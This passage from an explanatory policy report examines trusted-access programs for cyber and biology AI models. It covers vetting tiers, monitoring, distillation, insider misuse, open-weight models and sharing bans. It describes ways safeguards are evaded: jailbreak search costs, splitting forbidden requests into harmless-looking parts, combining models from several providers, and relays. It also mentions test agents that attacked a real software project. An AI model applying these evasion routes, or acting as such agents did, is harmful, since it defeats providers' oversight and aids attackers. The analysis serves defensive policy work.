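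In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time by default and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. A stolen Blue login would therefore be far less useful for this kind of work than a stolen Red one.

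### Who gets into the cybersecurity programs

OpenAI and Anthropic began with very different numbers of users. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was expanding its program in April 2026 to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started that month with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its first Mythos model too dangerous to release widely.

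Anthropic has since opened applications to many more users. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, in effect since October 2026. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
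| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every applicant must pass an identity or business check and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs independent evidence, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

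These requirements make it harder to create a new identity than a phone check does. An attacker can't register a company and get Red Team Access in the same week, though a patient one could set up companies in advance, as merchants did with Twitter accounts. Applicants who fail can try again after seven days, which helps honest firms with incomplete paperwork but also lets a dishonest one revise a false application.

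Approved users face further controls. Defense Access members' API keys expire within seven days. Under that limit, the criminals described earlier, who used a stolen key for about three weeks, would have needed at least three successive keys. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys from Defense Access members from 15 December 2026, and members of the two higher tiers already have to turn them off. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

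By default, Anthropic keeps members' requests and the answers they receive to check for misuse, and people may review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the standard retention period for Mythos models as 30 days. OpenAI also monitors its members and requires them to make a legal declaration that they will follow the rules.

Members need permission to resell their access. OpenAI forbids participants in its cyber program from sharing or selling access without written consent, and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. Anthropic approves each customer-facing service separately. In a managed service, for example, the member's staff operate the model, and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This rule directly targets relays, whose customers need to send the model their own questions.

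### Biology programs

One of OpenAI's several access routes for biologists is its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The program gives selected institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use before admitting it.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a trusted-access tier for its general-purpose models. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and propose research that fits their institution's mission. They also confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who oversees access. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

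OpenAI runs a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the model's first customers. OpenAI also offers to fund access for trusted developers building defenses against biological threats, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

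Anthropic has moved more slowly. In *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026), it announced the first participants in its biology program but did not say how many there were. A month later the program was still open only by invitation to selected American organisations, according to R&D World. By November researchers could apply.

### Two identical questions

Anthropic bases its case for these programs on the biological research described in the previous section, which it discovered through relays and banned accounts. In its September 2026 report on misuse, it argues that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends when highly technical research has both good and bad uses. It concludes that trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

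Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about how a virus evades the immune system. One wants to make a weapon and the rest want to make a vaccine. A classifier given only the question has to allow all 1,000 requests or block them all. Improving the classifier doesn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to identify the person who wants a weapon. A provider that knows where each person works and who supervises the research can use that information when deciding whom to give access.

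This is a strong argument against relying on classifiers alone, but a weaker one for the claim that vetting reveals intent. Anthropic's own example is Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They would have passed an honest interview about their purpose, and their institutions would have vouched for them.

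Vetting may be better at excluding institutions than at judging individuals. A provider can refuse a laboratory with military links in a country it doesn't trust, regardless of what the lab's scientists believe. But that decision depends on politics and intelligence as well as biology, which may be one reason Anthropic developed its program with the US government.

The argument also assumes that the benefits of advanced help with biology are too large to give up. Someone who thought the benefits were small could accept Anthropic's point about classifiers and still conclude that nobody should get the capability.

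### No distillation attempts against Mythos

Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the restricted models available during the period it studied. All the distillation campaigns it detected targeted generally available models.

Vetting would plausibly protect against distillation. Alibaba's campaign used about 25,000 fake accounts by Anthropic's June count, and nobody could get that many into a program with a few hundred members. A company that wanted Mythos's answers would have to use a genuine member, who would risk losing access.

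But the absence of observed attempts is weak evidence that this worked. Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, and a vetted security company that saved the model's answers for training would look much like any other customer. The models had also been available to few organisations, and only for a few months. And the public models were easier targets, so attackers might have left Mythos alone even if its vetting had been poor. Zhipu's switch from Fable to less protected models suggests that distillers choose easier targets.

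Someone distilling a model's capabilities may not need access to the restricted model. Anthropic found in experiments that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking, even when those answers contain little about either subject. The new model gets better at reasoning in general and doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. A provider that restricts every dangerous answer can therefore still pass on some of the capability through harmless ones.

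### The default refusal has to hold

Vetting adds little if attackers can get dangerous answers from an ordinary account. They will either break the default safeguards or get through the vetting, whichever is easier.

In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 100 accounts, costing $200 in total, to find a jailbreak when one attempt in 1,000 worked. Suppose it would cost $30,000 to set up a convincing security firm. Stricter vetting that raised this to $60,000 would burden honest applicants without affecting the attacker, who would still spend $200 on accounts. If the provider improved its safeguards until only one attempt in a million worked, the search would take about 100,000 accounts and cost $200,000. The fake firm would then be cheaper, and stricter vetting would start to help.

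OpenAI's figure of 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol leaves the strength of the default unclear. Any forbidden request might succeed by chance about once in 67 tries, in which case an attacker who lost an account after every ten attempts would need only about seven accounts. Or the model might always answer a few of the milder requests and never the others, in which case extra accounts wouldn't help. The test also covered only direct requests, not disguised ones.

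In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos's cyber capabilities. A week later it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. Its later tests of Fable 5.1, including work by outside testers, found no critical-severity jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. That is encouraging, but testers have limited time, and a model that refuses a direct question may still answer it when it is split into harmless-looking parts, as GPT-5 did in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

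A provider can make it harder for an attacker to get help with a project in separate parts if it refuses a much wider range of requests. Fable blocks professional biology in general, so many of the parts may be blocked too. This also blocks the work of honest biologists. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists in August, it told those in biology and chemistry that they would have to use its Opus models.

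The refusal also has to cover older models, or users will turn to those, as the influenza researcher described earlier did. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it blocked exploit creation at first and planned to give trusted Daybreak users more access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

### When a vetted user goes wrong

A thief can steal a vetted organisation's access, a dishonest employee can misuse it, or the organisation can lend it to someone else. Security companies are attractive targets because a break-in may give an attacker their customers' secrets as well as their AI accounts.

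The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each of 200 organisations has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one such breach is about 98%. If each organisation has 25 approved users, the provider is also trusting up to 5,000 people. One leak is useless for a job that needs thousands of accounts, but it may be enough for someone who wants a single working exploit.

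A good record in security work doesn't rule out criminal intent. One of the hackers whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies. The same hacker had broken into both companies and extorted them. Bug bounty hunters are among those Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access. Most are presumably honest, but a certificate or a list of past discoveries is much better evidence of skill than of intent.

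Monitoring is the main defence in all these cases. The provider knows which member an account belongs to, can compare the account's requests with the work the member described, and can withdraw access from the whole organisation. The attacker then has to compromise or create another vetted member, which takes far longer than buying another account. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to stop all misuse.

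Privacy arrangements weaken that answer. Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption from data retention use the cyber program internally without leaving a record of their requests. It is also introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where automated monitors can check it. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. This protects a hospital or bank that fears leaks, but if the customer is misusing the model, its own staff review the evidence.

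Companies that build restricted models into their own products extend access to their customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI allows Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to use its cyber models in security products and client work. Many more defenders benefit, but OpenAI depends on those companies to control what their customers can do with the models.

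Even a trustworthy user's agents may act in untrustworthy ways. AISI would pass almost any vetting, yet the agents in its July test attacked a real software project. OpenAI encourages Daybreak members to have software review an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them.

### Outsiders and gatekeepers

Large, established organisations are best able to pass vetting. A three-person biotechnology company may do excellent research but have no separate person to watch for insider threats. Anthropic offers individuals only its lowest cyber tier, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living can't get Red Team Access alone. The small companies and independent researchers who are excluded may have the fewest other resources.

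Foreign researchers face a further barrier. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Earlier, it had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and it restored access for some American organisations after the government approved. A hospital in another country could therefore lose a tool it relied on because of a decision it had no say in.

Providers can reduce this problem. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, and OpenAI accepts individual applicants to its cyber program. Providers could also let a university or professional body sponsor people who lack an institution of their own. Sponsorship would make it easier for a student to get access, but a sponsor could admit false applicants, as a careless member can in a vouching system.

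Vetting also gives AI companies power over other people's work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security firms now compete partly on their access to models, and the AI companies control that access. Anthropic sells its own security product, which runs on Mythos, so it may be judging applications from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion.

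Someone has to decide who gets access to a dangerous capability. Publishing the criteria, as Anthropic does in some detail, at least lets applicants see what they need. An independent panel with a right of appeal would better protect them against self-interested decisions, but it would need confidential information about attacks and could take longer than two days. Government involvement reduces the companies' power over science but transfers some of that power to a government with its own interests.

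### Going to another company

An attacker who can't get everything from one provider can combine models from several. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They used a capable model with strong safeguards for the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and a weaker model with poor safeguards for the easy but harmful parts. The combination produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone.

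Vetting at the first company doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never asks its model for anything restricted. Each provider also sees less of the project. If the attacker from the earlier example divides twelve requests evenly among four companies, each company receives only three, even if it links all of that person's accounts.

Criminals already use several models for different jobs. In addition to Claude, the dating app operation described earlier used a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for human workers, and a third model to edit the profile pictures. The biologists' relay platform sent each question to whichever company would answer it. If the models are equally capable, an attacker who does this faces only the weakest of the companies' safeguards.

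### Models without accounts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers or rented chips. Its developer can't ban users, log their requests or later restrict access to vetted users. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The main drawback of open-weight models for attackers is that they are less capable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that they take six to seven months to catch up in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, they will match the abilities GPT-5.6-Cyber had in August 2026 by about February or March 2027. The estimate is for overall performance, so a particular skill could arrive earlier or later.

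Vetted access in cybersecurity therefore gives defenders time. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber has found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system. These flaws could give an attacker greater control of a computer. If developers fixed 20 a week, they would finish in about 20 weeks, before open-weight models caught up. At ten a week, they would need about 40 weeks, and attackers with open-weight models could find many of the remaining flaws first. Users would also have to install the fixes.

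A similar delay may be less useful in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture. Epoch AI's figure also covers only cybersecurity, and the lag in biology may be different.

Some users already combine hosted and local models. Anthropic found a Chinese defense researcher who ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software for attacking air defenses. In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop rocket guidance software and built simulation tools that worked offline before Anthropic banned the group. Closing its accounts stopped further help from Claude, but the group still had the tools.

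### Sharing bans

If providers told one another whom they had banned, an attacker would find it harder to move between them. Some sharing already happens. Anthropic says that when the weapons developers in its September report also used other platforms, it passed its findings to those companies. It also published web addresses belonging to the dating app operation and gave Apple and Google further details privately.

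Anthropic describes exchanging findings about particular investigations, which is much narrower than sharing a list of everyone it has banned. The US government wants more cooperation, and in April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate against it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, considers these measures reasonable but doubts they will stop Chinese companies, and argues that restricting chip exports would do more.

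How much privacy customers lose depends on what the companies share. The web address of a criminal server reveals little about ordinary customers. A list of banned people would have to include something that identifies them, such as a phone, card or document number. A record that someone lost an account for asking about weapons is also sensitive, particularly if that person is a journalist or a novelist.

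Companies that share lists of banned customers could replace each phone number with a code computed by a hash function, but that alone offers little protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tried a billion a second could recover every number on a list in ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent outsiders from doing this, but any company that held the key still could. Other cryptographic methods can let two companies find the customers they have both banned without revealing the rest of their lists.

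Better cryptography wouldn't correct a mistaken ban, and sharing bans among providers could spread the mistake. If every provider had immediately copied the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed in the first half of 2026, those users might have lost access to several services at once and had to appeal to each. Sharing bans would also require companies to link each user's pseudonyms across services, which personhood credentials are designed to prevent.

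Providers could start by sharing the names of people and organisations they have removed from vetted programs for serious misuse. This list would be far shorter than a list of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in six months. Applicants to these programs have already identified themselves and could agree to the sharing before they join. Each provider should hear a listed applicant's side before refusing them, since the provider that removed them may have made a mistake or wanted to exclude a competitor.
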